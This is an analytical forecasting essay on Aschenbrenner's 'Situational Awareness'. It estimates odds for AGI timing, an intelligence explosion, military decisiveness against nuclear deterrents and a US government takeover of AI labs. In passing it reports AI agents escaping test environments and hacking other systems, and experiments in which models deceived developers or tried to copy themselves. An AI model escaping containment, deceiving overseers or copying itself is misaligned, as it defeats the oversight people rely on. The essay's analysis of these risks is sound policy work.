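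Given the first two links, a probability of 25% to 45% for link 3 seems defensible. Forethought's 20% is a sensible starting point, and the evidence from Anthropic justifies a higher figure. The estimate must also allow for a deliberate halt. OpenAI says it does not yet know how to safely reach full recursive self-improvement, and will slow or stop development if it cannot make its systems safe enough. It has already paused some training of its latest models for two weeks. A much longer pause after AGI could prevent an intelligence explosion that the returns to research would otherwise allow.

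## Evidence on military advantage and government control

An intelligence explosion would give its owner much better software and weapon designs, but for link 4 to hold, a short lead in these must also be enough to prevail against a rival with nuclear weapons. Aschenbrenner cites the Gulf War, in which the American-led coalition lost 31 tanks and destroyed more than 3,000, and Iran's attack on Israel with 300 missiles, of which Israel and its allies reportedly intercepted 99%.

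That missile defence was a great success against conventional warheads, but with a 99% success rate, three out of 300 missiles still get through. If those three carried nuclear warheads, they could destroy three cities.

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) separates two kinds of advantage. "Subnuclear dominance" would let a state overpower others with cyberweapons or drones while their nuclear deterrents still worked. A "strategic monopoly" would also remove those deterrents. The Gulf War and the Iranian attack are evidence for subnuclear dominance, but link 4 requires a strategic monopoly.

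### Finding every submarine

The political scientist James Fearon answers Aschenbrenner in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection from the research organisation RAND and the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House. He argues that nuclear weapons changed war because a state can use them to destroy an enemy's cities without first defeating its army. North Korea has 7% as many people as the United States and a tiny economy, yet its nuclear forces make it quite safe from invasion. A rival with a much larger economy or better drones would still face the threat of a nuclear attack on its cities.

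In an interview on the 80,000 Hours podcast, Nikita Lalwani and Sam Winter-Levy describe three ways to remove a rival's ability to strike back. Lalwani worked on technology policy at the White House, and Winter-Levy studies AI and security at the Carnegie Endowment. The table combines their account with Fearon's and with countermeasures suggested in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI* (Goldstein and Salib, 2025).

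| Method | How AI might help | How a rival might respond |
|---|---|---|
| Destroy the weapons before launch | Combine sonar, magnetic and satellite data to find submarines and mobile launchers | Use decoys and jamming, or hide weapons on the seabed or in the attacker's own country |
| Stop the launch order | Hack or disable communication networks | Disconnect systems from networks, let more people order a launch, or build a "dead hand" that launches automatically |
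| Intercept the missiles | Track them better and mass-produce interceptors | Use missiles that change course, nuclear torpedoes or smuggled bombs |

Some of the responses are very dangerous. A dead hand could start a nuclear war by accident, and giving more officers the power to launch makes an unauthorised attack more likely. But a government that expected to lose its deterrent might accept those risks.

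Submarines are probably the hardest target. They can hide in tens of millions of square miles of ocean, seawater blocks radar, and engineers have made them so quiet that they sometimes collide with one another. Winter-Levy thinks AI could help find them by picking out faint signals from thousands of sensors, but a rival could confuse the search by playing recordings of submarines under water. He cites a paper in which Tom Stefanick expects missile submarines to remain a reliable deterrent for at least 20 years. That forecast may not hold in an intelligence explosion, because 20 years of research would take only two years at ten times the usual pace.

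A disarming strike also has to succeed against nearly every weapon at once. Suppose a rival has ten submarines and 100 mobile launchers, and the attacker has a 99% chance of destroying each. If the chances are independent, the attacker has only a 33% chance of destroying all 110. At 99.9% each, at least one still survives 10% of the time. Winter-Levy says a single submarine can carry as many as 200 warheads.

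The correlation objection also applies to the strike, which is a chain of steps. A sensor network that can find one submarine can probably find others, which would raise the chance of complete success well above 33%. However, a decoy that works against the network once may work every time, and the attacker cannot test this by rehearsing the whole strike.

Fearon emphasizes this lack of testing. He thinks AGI is unlikely to give anyone "high confidence" in a disarming strike, because thousands of uncertain steps would have to go right the first time. But link 4 requires the ability to disarm a rival, and a state could have that ability without being sure of it. Its leaders might then be afraid to use that ability, and a rival that doubted it might refuse to give in.

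Fearon also objects that if superintelligence can do anything physics allows, no one can argue about its limits. This is a fair complaint, although a forecaster estimating link 4 has to assume that superintelligence exists. Lalwani accepts that a very fast transition "could really change the calculus". Goldstein and Salib, an AI safety researcher and a law professor, say Aschenbrenner could be right but they remain unsure.

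### Time to build and time to respond

Even a perfect weapon design still has to be produced and deployed. Fearon points out that a new drone swarm needs factories, supply chains and trained soldiers, and that people with conflicting interests have to agree on thousands of small decisions. Aschenbrenner argues that robots would build the factories. He thinks the economy could plausibly grow by tens of percent a year once robots can do most physical work, and he imagines billions of drones.

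AI may speed up research much more than construction. If it makes research ten times as fast, a three-month lead amounts to 30 months of progress at the old pace, but the leader still has only three months to build anything. A network of sensors across the oceans, for example, would need a huge number of underwater vehicles, and some of them would have to operate in waters where the rival could destroy them.

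A short lead is more useful for attacks that need little new equipment. Aschenbrenner suggests that the first superintelligent systems could shut down a rival's forces by hacking, or that a few drones could threaten the rival's leaders. Fearon replies that an attacker could disable a rival's communications only temporarily, so it would also have to destroy the rival's weapons or overthrow its government. Goldstein and Salib note that nuclear weapons use old, simple technology and are not connected to networks, so nobody can hack them directly. The systems that carry launch orders may be easier targets.

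Defenders can also start preparing before the explosion. Russia has developed Poseidon, a long-range nuclear-powered torpedo, apparently because it worried about American missile defences. RAND strategists want the United States to prepare too. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) puts resilience and countermeasures ahead of winning the race to advanced AI. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* (Mazarr) recommends resilience together with mutual restraint. The more governments follow such advice, the longer the lead an attacker would need.

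### How far behind the rivals are

The gap between American and Chinese models gives a rough idea of the lead that might exist when an explosion begins. The best Chinese models are open-weight, meaning anyone can download them. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures how long ago a publicly available closed model first matched the score of each leading open model. On December 3, 2026, the best open model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind. It was 64 days behind when its developer released the weights a month earlier, because the gap grows by a day each day until a better open model appears.

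Other measures give longer gaps. Epoch AI's capabilities index has shown an average gap of four months since January 2026. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, put the gap at four to six months on public tests and eight to ten months on tests with secret questions. The difference suggests that public tests overstate the ability of some open models. In October 2026 Epoch AI estimated a gap of six to seven months in hacking ability, which may matter more for military use than an average score.

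All these figures could understate the American lead, because laboratories do not release their best models. In November 2026, Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* that Anthropic and OpenAI have models far more powerful than their public ones. Chinese laboratories may also have better models than they release, but a company that gives its weights away probably has less reason to delay a release.

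Aschenbrenner expected that American algorithms might soon provide the same advantage as a computing cluster 10 or even 100 times as large. He expected effective compute to grow tenfold a year, so this would be a lead of one to two years. He warned that Chinese spies would steal the algorithms unless the laboratories improved their security. Dubach argues that China caught up in a different way. The Chinese company DeepSeek used published papers and reverse engineering, which better security would not have prevented, to reproduce American advances in reasoning models on a much smaller budget.

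Link 4 concerns the value of a lead, so a gap of three to ten months does not refute it. But with a gap that short, link 4 may depend on Aschenbrenner's more tentative claim, about a lead of months. His firmer claim, about a lead of a couple of years, applies only if the American lead grows.

### Sabotage

A rival that expects to lose its deterrent may attack first. Hendrycks, who runs an AI safety organisation, wrote a paper with a former head of Google and the founder of the AI data company Scale AI. They expect states to sabotage any AI project that threatens to dominate them, and call this threat mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. A state could begin by spying, then secretly corrupt a rival's training runs, then openly attack its power supplies or cooling systems, and finally fire missiles at its data centres. Building the data centres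 underground would take three to five times as long and would not keep out hackers or disloyal staff.

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) points out that the threat keeps the peace only if each side can see what the other is doing and is able to sabotage it. A rival's progress may be hard to see. American aircraft detected the first Soviet atomic test in 1949 by collecting radioactive debris on paper filters, but an article from the Modern War Institute at West Point argues that superintelligence would probably leave no such clear sign, and that perhaps neither side would know when the other had reached it. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if better security made secret sabotage impossible, only the threat of missile attacks would remain, which would be dangerously unstable.

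Karl Mueller of RAND, another contributor to the collection by Kreps and colleagues, stresses that peace depends on what leaders believe about AI. A government could start a war to prevent a disarming strike that was never technically possible. Aschenbrenner also expects the incentives to strike first to be "tremendous" at the start.

A forecaster estimating the whole chain can easily count sabotage twice. Sabotage that stops the intelligence explosion makes link 3 fail, so her figure for link 3 already accounts for it. For link 4, she needs to consider only sabotage that happens after superintelligence exists but before its owner has a decisive weapon.

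If the first three links hold, a probability of 15% to 35% for link 4 seems reasonable. Disarming a nuclear rival is much harder than defeating its army, and hiding a few weapons is much easier than finding all of them. The range is wide because nobody, including experts on nuclear weapons, has experience of superintelligence. The probability of subnuclear dominance is much higher, probably above 60%, and such dominance might be enough to change world politics. Goldstein and Salib think that if the United States lost the race, it could still defend its territory but could no longer project military power around the world.

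### Two precedents for The Project

Link 5, the state takeover, depends on what officials do before they know whether link 4 is true. Aschenbrenner's precedents are Covid and the Manhattan Project, in which governments started slowly and then responded suddenly. In 1939 Albert Einstein warned President Roosevelt about atomic weapons in a letter drafted by the physicist Leo Szilard, who believed that official sluggishness then delayed the work by at least a year. In 1941 the American committee in charge ignored a British report on the bomb for months, and the full-scale effort began that December.

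Both cases show that Washington can move quickly after a slow start, but they are weaker evidence that it would take control of private companies. In 2020 Congress sent money to households and businesses, and the government bought vaccines from private firms without taking the firms over. In 1941 no company was close to building an atomic bomb, so the government had to create the project itself. AI companies already have the researchers, the chips and investors willing to pay for more. Dubach notes that OpenAI and its partners announced a plan to spend $500 billion over four years on the Stargate data-centre project. If companies and investors pay for the computing power, officials have less need to ask Congress for trillions.

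The atomic precedent also gives no reliable date, because the result depends on where the count starts. About 28 months passed between Einstein's letter and the full-scale effort. Counting 28 months from the end of 2023, by which time AI had been the subject of Senate hearings and a summit of world leaders, gives April 2026. Counting from September 2026, when the White House and AI companies signed an agreement on AI safety, gives January 2029, just after Aschenbrenner's window closes.

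### Leicht's doubts after two years

In 2024 Leicht doubted that early AGI would alarm officials in time for them to set up a national project. He also doubted that companies would reach early AGI. GPT-4 had impressed people less than the models before it, businesses were adopting AI slowly, and investors might stop paying for larger computing clusters if the next few generations of models earned too little. The concern about earnings has been wrong so far, since the revenue of the leading AI companies has grown several-fold each year since he wrote.

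Frightening events have also come earlier than he expected. Aschenbrenner had suggested that AI hacking critical systems by itself might alarm Washington. Reuters reported in December 2026 that Anthropic and OpenAI had both disclosed cases of AI agents escaping from test environments and hacking other systems. Newsweek's *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks* reported an FBI warning from the same month that criminals and other attackers using AI had been targeting critical infrastructure around the world since at least October. These events did not lead to a government takeover. Leicht may therefore be right that a decisive response is unlikely even though the alarm came in time, because officials who are worried about AI can still prefer a smaller step.

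Leicht's warning that laboratories might hide their progress to avoid nationalization is still relevant. Axios reported that staff at Anthropic and OpenAI were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only, for safety reasons. If companies withheld models for either reason, the public would see less of what AI can do. Officials might also see less, unless the companies showed them the models privately.

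### What Washington has done

In the two years after the essays appeared, much of American policy moved away from The Project. Aschenbrenner had wanted the United States to keep its chips and data centres out of dictatorships. Dubach reports that in May 2025 the Trump administration scrapped a rule limiting AI chip exports. That December, Trump said that Nvidia could sell some advanced chips to China in return for a 25% payment to the government. The administration also approved large sales to the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia.

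The closest match in language was the November 2025 executive order on the Genesis Mission, which likened the mission to the Manhattan Project. The order directs the Department of Energy's national laboratories to use AI to speed up science, but it did not put the government in charge of the companies building the most capable models. Hendrycks and colleagues report that an advisory commission to Congress has gone further and proposed a Manhattan Project to build superintelligence. They oppose the idea because China could easily see such a site and attack it.

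The Defense Department has become an important customer. Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with it, and Claude was the first model the government authorised for use on classified networks. The relationship broke down after Anthropic wanted assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon labelled the company a supply chain risk. An appeals court upheld the label by two votes to one on September 25, 2026, and Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case in October, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*. In August, a California court had found that a similar label, under a different law, was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech.

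The dispute is evidence that the administration will use force of law against a leading laboratory. But the Pentagon was demanding freedom to use a finished model as it liked, not the right to decide which models Anthropic trains. The label also pushes the company away from the government rather than absorbing it. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer explains in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* that the majority accepted the argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. This part of the case may matter more later, because a future government could use similar reasoning to demand control over how companies build their models.

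Four days after the ruling, President Trump and AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. The name is misleading because an executive order issued the same day told federal agencies to call all AI "Super Intelligence", as the law firm Arnold & Porter explains in *What's In A Name?*. According to Reuters (*Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, December 2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have until December 31 to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by January 31, 2027.

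The table compares these steps with the definitions of a state takeover.

| Reading of link 5 | What it requires | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow | A merger of the laboratories or public ownership | Not met: the Accord's six companies are still separate |
| Fair | The government has the final say over the main effort to build AGI | Not met: the companies still decide what to train |
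| Broad | Close cooperation in which companies keep the final say | Arguably met by military contracts and the Accord |

Dubach also found that by May 2026 Congress had not appropriated trillions of dollars and the government had not used the Defense Production Act, which lets it direct private industry, to set up a national AGI project. The autumn measures rely on promises and audits, which need far less public money.

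Some proposals would increase state control without fulfilling the forecast. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill in September 2026 that would ban superintelligent AI and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. Link 5 holds only if a government builds AGI, so a successful ban would make it fail.

The window for link 5 closes at the end of 2028. The present administration will be in office until January 2029, so the outcome depends almost entirely on one president and the Congress elected in November 2026. If the first four links hold, officials will have seen AI take over a researcher's whole job by the end of 2027, with at least a year left to act. They have already shown they will pressure a laboratory. But they have easier options than taking control of one, and most of their AI policy so far has favoured private companies.

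A conditional probability of 25% to 45% seems reasonable on the fair reading, perhaps 5% to 15% on the narrow reading, and more than 90% on the broad one. These estimates should depend little on whether superintelligence eventually proves decisive in war.

### If one link breaks

Dubach checked Aschenbrenner's forecasts against events up to May 21, 2026, and found that the technical ones had fared much better than the political ones. Aschenbrenner had predicted that models would improve greatly if they reasoned for longer before answering, and OpenAI released its first reasoning model within months. He also expected models to master a test of graduate-level science within a generation or two. The best score was about 60% when he made the forecast and 94% by May 2026. He was also early in arguing that electricity would limit American data centres more than chips would. On the political side,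 Dubach found that laboratories had not merged, democracies had not formed a coalition, and export controls had loosened.

His explanation is that computing power and energy use follow fairly regular trends, while policy depends on elections and shifting alliances. This is plausible, but most of the technical forecasts Dubach scores concerned the first two years, whereas The Project was not due until late 2026 at the earliest, so he calls his political verdict provisional. The technical forecasts that came true also required less than the technical links do. A model can answer graduate-level science questions long before it can do a researcher's whole job, so the scorecard supports link 1 much more than links 2 and 3.

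Dubach also calls the essay "a series-circuit argument", in which one failed component breaks the circuit. The comparison is correct if the circuit stands for the whole chain. For example, if the government never takes control, Aschenbrenner's full forecast is wrong even if all his other predictions are right.

A later link in the forecast chain can fail while earlier ones hold, unlike a simple series circuit, where one burned-out bulb makes all the others go dark. If Congress refuses to fund a national project, existing chips keep working and AI can still learn to do research. Dubach's scorecard shows technical forecasts succeeding while political ones fail. An early failure does more damage, since a lack of AGI would rule out the intelligence explosion and remove much of the reason for a government takeover.

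The absence of a government takeover by the forecast date is weak evidence against the earlier links. Suppose, for illustration, that the first three technical links have a 20% chance of all holding, and that a takeover by the end of 2028 has a 40% chance if they do and a 10% chance if they don't. If 2028 ends without a takeover, the chance of the whole chain falls to zero, but the chance that those links all hold only falls from 20% to about 14%.

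Dubach includes another component, that AI stays under human control. He argues that a national project would be reckless without such control, and he thinks experiments since 2024, in which models deceived their developers or tried to copy themselves, cast doubt on Aschenbrenner's optimism. This is a good objection to Aschenbrenner's advice but a weaker one to the forecast, because governments sometimes do reckless things, and officials might take over because an AI system's makers could not control it.

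## Estimates for the whole chain in 2024 and now

When Zvi Mowshowitz reviewed *Situational Awareness* in 2024, he split it into about forty claims and judged each one on the assumption that all or many of the others were right. These conditional judgements let him see which claims the rest depend on. He concluded that if AI does not soon start to speed up its own development, the US government will not attempt The Project, but poor security at the laboratories will still be a problem. If a Chinese victory in the race would do little harm, that would change Aschenbrenner's advice but not his forecast, because American officials would fear that victory anyway.

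Mowshowitz also gave rough probabilities. Five of them correspond loosely to the five links.

| Claim, if the earlier ones are right | Mowshowitz in 2024 |
|---|---|
| The trends in computing power and training continue | 85% |
| They produce roughly the abilities Aschenbrenner expects | 50% |
| AI that can do research transforms the world within a few years | 90% |
| A lead of a few months is decisive, even against nuclear weapons | 90% |
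| The government takes at least as much control as Aschenbrenner predicts | 70% |

These figures multiply to 24%. Mowshowitz did not multiply them, and he warned that they were tentative and that readers would find inconsistencies. The chain they describe is also less demanding than Aschenbrenner's, because the 50% has no 2027 deadline and the 70% includes a soft nationalization in which officials might not really be in charge. A prediction market that Mowshowitz ran gave a 33% chance that AI could replace a remote worker by the end of 2027. Using that in place of the first two figures lowers the product to 19%.

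In a reply to the review, David Manheim, who works on AI risk, questioned whether the last step fits with the others. In Aschenbrenner's scenario, officials understand AI's military value quickly enough to take over the laboratories, yet never conclude that they would lose control of what they are building. If officials are that perceptive, they might try to stop the work instead, and link 5 would fail.

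### Published figures for parts of the chain

Nobody seems to have published a probability for all five links together, as Allyn-Feuer and Sanders did for their ten steps to transformative AGI. The available figures cover the end of the chain.

The most careful of these estimates comes from a 2025 workshop described in *The US Government's Role in Advanced AI Development*. Anderson-Samways and Delaney asked six professional forecasters and five experts on American AI policy to imagine that someone in the United States builds the first AI system that makes research on algorithms ten times as fast, and does so by the end of 2035. The participants estimated the chance that the government would decide when to start and stop developing that system and would also acquire the finished model. Their average was 34%, with a 90% range of 11% to 61%. The forecasters averaged 28% and the policy experts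 40%.

The forecasters thought a government-led consortium of laboratories was the most likely form, at 14%, and gave a 4% chance to nationalizing a company partway through. They also saw data on 35 earlier American technologies. The government had led 78% of the very expensive projects but 23% of the notable advances in AI. According to Anderson-Samways and Delaney, the discussion hardly changed anyone's estimate. One argument for a low figure was that a tenfold speed-up in research would not attract much public attention, so officials might react too late.

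The 34% falls within the 25% to 45% that the evidence supports for link 5, but the workshop question described a different event. It allowed seven more years, did not assume that superintelligence is militarily decisive, and excluded a takeover after the first such system exists.

Prediction sites host forecasts of a takeover that don't assume any earlier link in the chain. On Metaculus' *Will the US government take control of any US AI company* (2025), 82 forecasters gave a 20% chance before 2029. In mid-2026, according to Octagon AI, traders on the betting exchange Kalshi put the chance of the government taking operational control of a private AI company or project before 2030 at 40%. One extra year is unlikely to double the probability, so the two groups probably disagree, though few people had traded on Kalshi. Another market, *Will the US government take control of OpenAI or its major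 technologies*, stood at 37% in November 2024, and had risen by 15 points when Aschenbrenner's essays appeared. Like the forecasters in Istanbul, the traders may have been responding to new information or only to a vivid story.

### Three readers and an undecided one

Readers have to supply their own figures for the whole chain. The table shows estimates for three invented readers in June 2024. Each figure is conditional on the links above it holding.

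| Link | Enthusiast | Moderate | Sceptic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Compute growth | 90% | 80% | 70% |
| 2. AGI timing | 70% | 40% | 10% |
| 3. Intelligence explosion | 70% | 40% | 20% |
| 4. Military decisiveness | 60% | 35% | 20% |
| 5. State takeover | 60% | 35% | 20% |
| Whole chain | 16% | 1.6% | 0.06% |

The enthusiast thinks every link is more likely than not, but gives the whole chain less than a one-in-six chance. Her estimate for the chain is about 280 times the sceptic's, although their estimates for any single link differ by at most a factor of seven.

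Suppose a fourth reader thinks each of these views is equally likely to be right. Her probability for the chain should be the average of 16%, 1.6% and 0.06%, which is 5.8%. If she instead averages the three figures for each link and multiplies the averages, she gets 2.0%.

The lower answer is wrong because it keeps her trust in the three readers fixed. Her figure for link 3 applies only to futures in which links 1 and 2 have held. The enthusiast expected them to hold and the sceptic did not, so in those futures she should trust the enthusiast more. The next table shows this shift.

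| Link | Trust in the enthusiast before this link | Undecided reader's conditional figure | Simple average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33% | 80% | 80% |
| 2 | 38% | 42.5% | 40% |
| 3 | 62% | 57% | 43% |
| 4 | 76% | 54% | 38% |
| 5 | 85% | 56% | 38% |

The probabilities in the middle column multiply to 5.8%, and those in the last column to 2.0%. As in the two-world model, the links share a cause, which here is the possibility that one person is right about AI in general.

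About nine-tenths of the 5.8% comes from the enthusiast's estimate. If the undecided reader gave the enthusiast a 10% chance of being right and split the rest evenly between the other two, her figure would fall to 2.3%. Her figure depends far more on the weight she gives the enthusiast than on whether the moderate puts link 4 at 35% or 40%.

### When links come true

If links 1 and 2 both hold by the end of 2027, three links remain. The chance that all three hold is then 25% for the enthusiast, 4.9% for the moderate and 0.8% for the sceptic. The undecided reader, trusting each view equally, would average these and get 10%.

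But she should no longer trust them equally. The enthusiast had given the first two links a 63% chance of holding, the moderate 32% and the sceptic 7%. Under Bayes' rule, she should now trust them in proportion to those figures, which gives the enthusiast a weight of 62%, the moderate 31% and the sceptic 7%. Her estimate for the chain is then 17%, about three times what it was in 2024. The shorter list of steps accounts for the rise from 5.8% to 10%, and the enthusiast's better record accounts for the rise from 10% to 17%.

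If link 1 holds and link 2 fails, the chain's probability is zero. Her trust in the enthusiast falls to 20%, and she should also take the enthusiast's views on superintelligence in the 2030s less seriously.

As of December 2026, link 1 has nearly come true, but link 2 has not. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026), a June post on the Effective Altruism Forum, rated three of Aschenbrenner's forecasts as on track, including the pace of scaling. AGI by 2027 was still open. *How did Leo do?* (2026), a March evaluation produced largely with the AI model Claude, called revenue the clearest miss. The best figure was $60 billion a year, against a forecast of $100 billion by the middle of 2026. The shortfall matters little for link 1, which requires computing power rather than profits, and commenters considered missing by less than half, with months to go, a respectable result.

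The evidence for link 2 is mixed. *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* (Fist, Khan and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic's models improved performance by 97% in an open-ended project on AI safety, while two human researchers given similar time managed 23%. It also cites a simple METR forecast from February 2026 in which AI can do more than 99% of AI research tasks by 2032, which would be more than four years too late. OpenAI's target date for an automated researcher also falls after the deadline.

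The undecided reader therefore can't use her 17% estimate yet, because it assumes that link 2 holds. If she treats link 1 as settled and gives link 2 one chance in three, close to the middle of the range the evidence supports, her estimate for the whole chain is a third of 17%, or 5.7%. This is almost the same as her 2024 estimate. The good news about compute raised it, but link 2 now looks a little less likely than the 42.5% she would have given it in 2024, because only a year is left.

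### An estimate from the evidence

The three readers are hypothetical, so the 5.7% is an example of how to update, not a forecast. A forecast has to use the ranges the evidence supports for each link. The table multiplies the low ends of those ranges together, and does the same for the midpoints and the high ends.

| Link | Range | Running product, low | Running product, middle | Running product, high |
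|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Compute growth | 90–95% | 90% | 93% | 95% |
| 2. AGI timing | 25–40% | 23% | 30% | 38% |
| 3. Intelligence explosion | 25–45% | 5.6% | 11% | 17% |
| 4. Military decisiveness | 15–35% | 0.8% | 2.6% | 6.0% |
| 5. State takeover | 25–45% | 0.2% | 0.9% | 2.7% |

The chain therefore has a probability of about 1%. If the low ends and the high ends are equally likely to be right, the probability is the average of 0.2% and 2.7%, or about 1.5%. This is higher than the middle column for the same reason that 5.8% is higher than 2.0%. Any estimate from 0.2% to 3% seems defensible.

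The middle column's ranges for links 3 to 5 may be too low. They are supposed to be conditional on the earlier links coming true, but they may not fully reflect this. If AGI arrived on time and an intelligence explosion followed, Aschenbrenner would have been right about the two most surprising parts of his forecast, and his military judgement might deserve more weight than it gets today. The high ends for the last three links and the midpoints for the first two give 2.1% for the whole chain. To reach 10%, someone who accepts those midpoints would have to give the last three links a one-in-three chance of all holding, or about 69% each.

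The estimate would have been similar in 2024. Mowshowitz's market put the probability of something like the first two links together at 33%, and multiplying that by today's midpoints for the other three gives 1.0%. Much of what Aschenbrenner forecast about technology has come true since then, but the 33% already reflected a good deal of that expected progress, and the deadline for link 2 is now closer.

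### Looser readings of the last two links

Link 5 is the easiest to interpret loosely. The broad reading requires only close cooperation, and the evidence for that is already strong. In May 2026 Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let officials test new models before release, according to the Washington Examiner's *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government* (2026). In August the leading developers met officials at the White House, and the meeting produced a voluntary framework for government review of frontier models, according to Nolan's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (2026). The framework is confidential, and in September the advocacy group ARI (2026) sent President Trump a coalition letter asking him to publish it.

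If all three invented readers raise link 5 to 95%, their figures for the chain become 25%, 4.3% and 0.3%. The same change raises the undecided reader's figure from 5.8% to 9.9%. Raising link 5 further could not take it above 10.4%, her figure for the first four links. The next table shows the effect of similar changes on the estimate from the evidence, with the other links at their midpoints.

| Reading | Figure used | Whole chain |
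|---|---|---|
| Merger or public ownership | 10% for link 5 | 0.3% |
| Government has the final say | 35% for link 5 | 0.9% |
| Superiority short of disarming a nuclear rival | 60% for link 4, 35% for link 5 | 2.2% |
| Close cooperation counts as a takeover | 95% for link 5 | 2.5% |
| Both of the looser readings | 60% for link 4, 95% for link 5 | 6.0% |

The chain is improbable even in the row with the highest estimates, because links 2 and 3 alone lower its probability to about 11%. The broad reading also removes most of the forecast's content, since the voluntary commitments of 2023 already nearly met it.

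The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* describes formal seizure as the far end of a continuum, and suggests asking who has custody of a system, who may use it and who can authorise its release. A government could gain the power to block releases while companies still decided what to train. That would be more than cooperation but less than The Project, in Aschenbrenner's terms.

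### Takeovers without an explosion

The state could also take control for reasons unrelated to an intelligence explosion or a decisive weapon. In June 2026 Trump said the government might take ownership stakes in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. Tech Times' *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes In OpenAI* (2026) described a proposed public wealth fund to which OpenAI would donate shares, and noted that Bernie Sanders wanted to go further. A large enough stake might let officials decide what a laboratory trains, but a minority stake would not.

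Some of the pressure for state control comes from ordinary politics. Ackerman (2026), in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, argues from the left that oligarchs should not control a technology that threatens people's jobs, freedom and lives. The R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) opposes state control, but lists job protection and wealth-sharing among the usual arguments for it, along with safety and security. Mass unemployment among office workers could make such arguments popular even if AI could never do research by itself. A theft of model weights, a severe cyberattack or a false alarm about a rival's weapons might persuade officials sooner.

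Suppose that if any of the first four links fails, the enthusiast gives a takeover by the end of 2028 a 20% chance, the moderate 15% and the sceptic 10%. These figures are also illustrations.

| | Enthusiast | Moderate | Sceptic | Undecided reader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Takeover as part of the whole chain | 16% | 1.6% | 0.06% | 5.8% |
| Takeover by any other route | 15% | 14% | 10% | 13% |
| Any takeover | 31% | 16% | 10% | 19% |

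The estimates differ 280-fold for the whole chain but only threefold for a takeover. Two people can therefore disagree strongly about *Situational Awareness* and still make similar plans for government control of AI.

If the chain's probability is about 1% and the 20% on Metaculus is right, an even larger share of the chance of a takeover, more than nine-tenths, lies in futures where at least one earlier link fails. The comparison is approximate because control of any American AI company would count toward the Metaculus forecast, while link 5 requires control of the main effort.

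### What a low probability means for decisions

Each of Aschenbrenner's recommendations would be useful in a particular set of futures. For most of them, that set is much more likely than the 1% chance that all five links hold. The table uses the midpoints again.

| Recommendation | Links it needs | Chance that they hold |
|---|---|---|
| Protect model weights and research secrets from theft | 1 at most | 93% or more |
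| Prepare for laboratories that automate their research | 1 and 2 | 30% |
| Keep enough of a lead to slow down for safety during an explosion | 1 to 3 | 11% |
| Race to superintelligence for a decisive military advantage | 1 to 4 | 2.6% |
| Offer China a settlement once American victory is certain | All five | 0.9% |

The case for better security depends least on the forecast chain. Companies and governments already have reason to steal the best models, so protecting those models would be worthwhile even if AI progress stopped. The case for building data centres and power stations in the United States is similar, because ordinary demand for AI would use them. Mowshowitz rejected many of Aschenbrenner's conclusions but agreed with him on both measures, whether or not AGI was near.

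Fist and colleagues chose only policies that would have benefits even if automated AI research and its dangers proved unlikely. Several of the 23 resemble Aschenbrenner's advice, including guidelines for protecting model weights, more electricity, American data centres and tighter controls on chips. They also want the US government to use its existing dialogue with China to agree on how to manage rapid AI progress.

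On that last point they differ from Aschenbrenner, who would wait to offer China a deal until it is clear that the United States will decisively win. Washington would promise not to interfere in China's affairs and would share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence, and in return China would accept safety rules. This plan requires the government to control a superintelligence that can defeat any rival, so every step in the chain must happen. The chance of that happening by the route he describes is about 1%, although the government might bargain well with a smaller lead. Refusing to negotiate in the meantime therefore risks giving up an earlier deal for an opportunity that will probably never come that way.

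A president deciding whether to launch the Project needs to know what it would achieve, not the probability of link 5, which is her own choice. Aschenbrenner argues that "security alone is sufficient" to justify it. That argument depends on AI being worth stealing and on the government being better than the companies at protecting it, but not on link 3 or link 4. A president could accept both assumptions and still prefer strict security rules to a merger.

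The case for haste depends on link 4. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports that in RAND's exercises with policy experts, participants who thought AGI would give a lasting advantage to whoever had it first recommended a more aggressive response, one that would bypass the government's normal procedures. A disagreement about submarines and missile defence can therefore lead to one about whether to follow those procedures.

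A small chance can still justify action if the stakes are high enough. Suppose, for illustration, that a crash programme to reach superintelligence first would be worth 100 units if links 1 to 4 all held, and would waste 5 units otherwise. The programme breaks even when the chance that all four hold is 5/105, or 4.8%. The undecided reader of 2024, who put that chance at 10.4%, should support the programme, while someone who accepts the 2.6% in the table should oppose it.

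That calculation assumes people can control the superintelligence they build. In his review, Mowshowitz put the chance of solving this problem at perhaps 40% with several extra years and about 10% with little time. At 40%, the undecided reader's 10.4% falls to 4.2%, and the programme no longer breaks even. The true result would be worse, because losing control of a superintelligence would be a loss of far more than 5 units.

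Small chances of harm also count. If the military lead were worth 100 units and a great-power war were ten times as bad, a crash programme that raised the probability of war by one percentage point would have an expected loss of 10 units. Its expected gain, at a probability of 2.6%, would be only 2.6 units. People who defend a race because its stakes are enormous have to weigh its dangers the same way.

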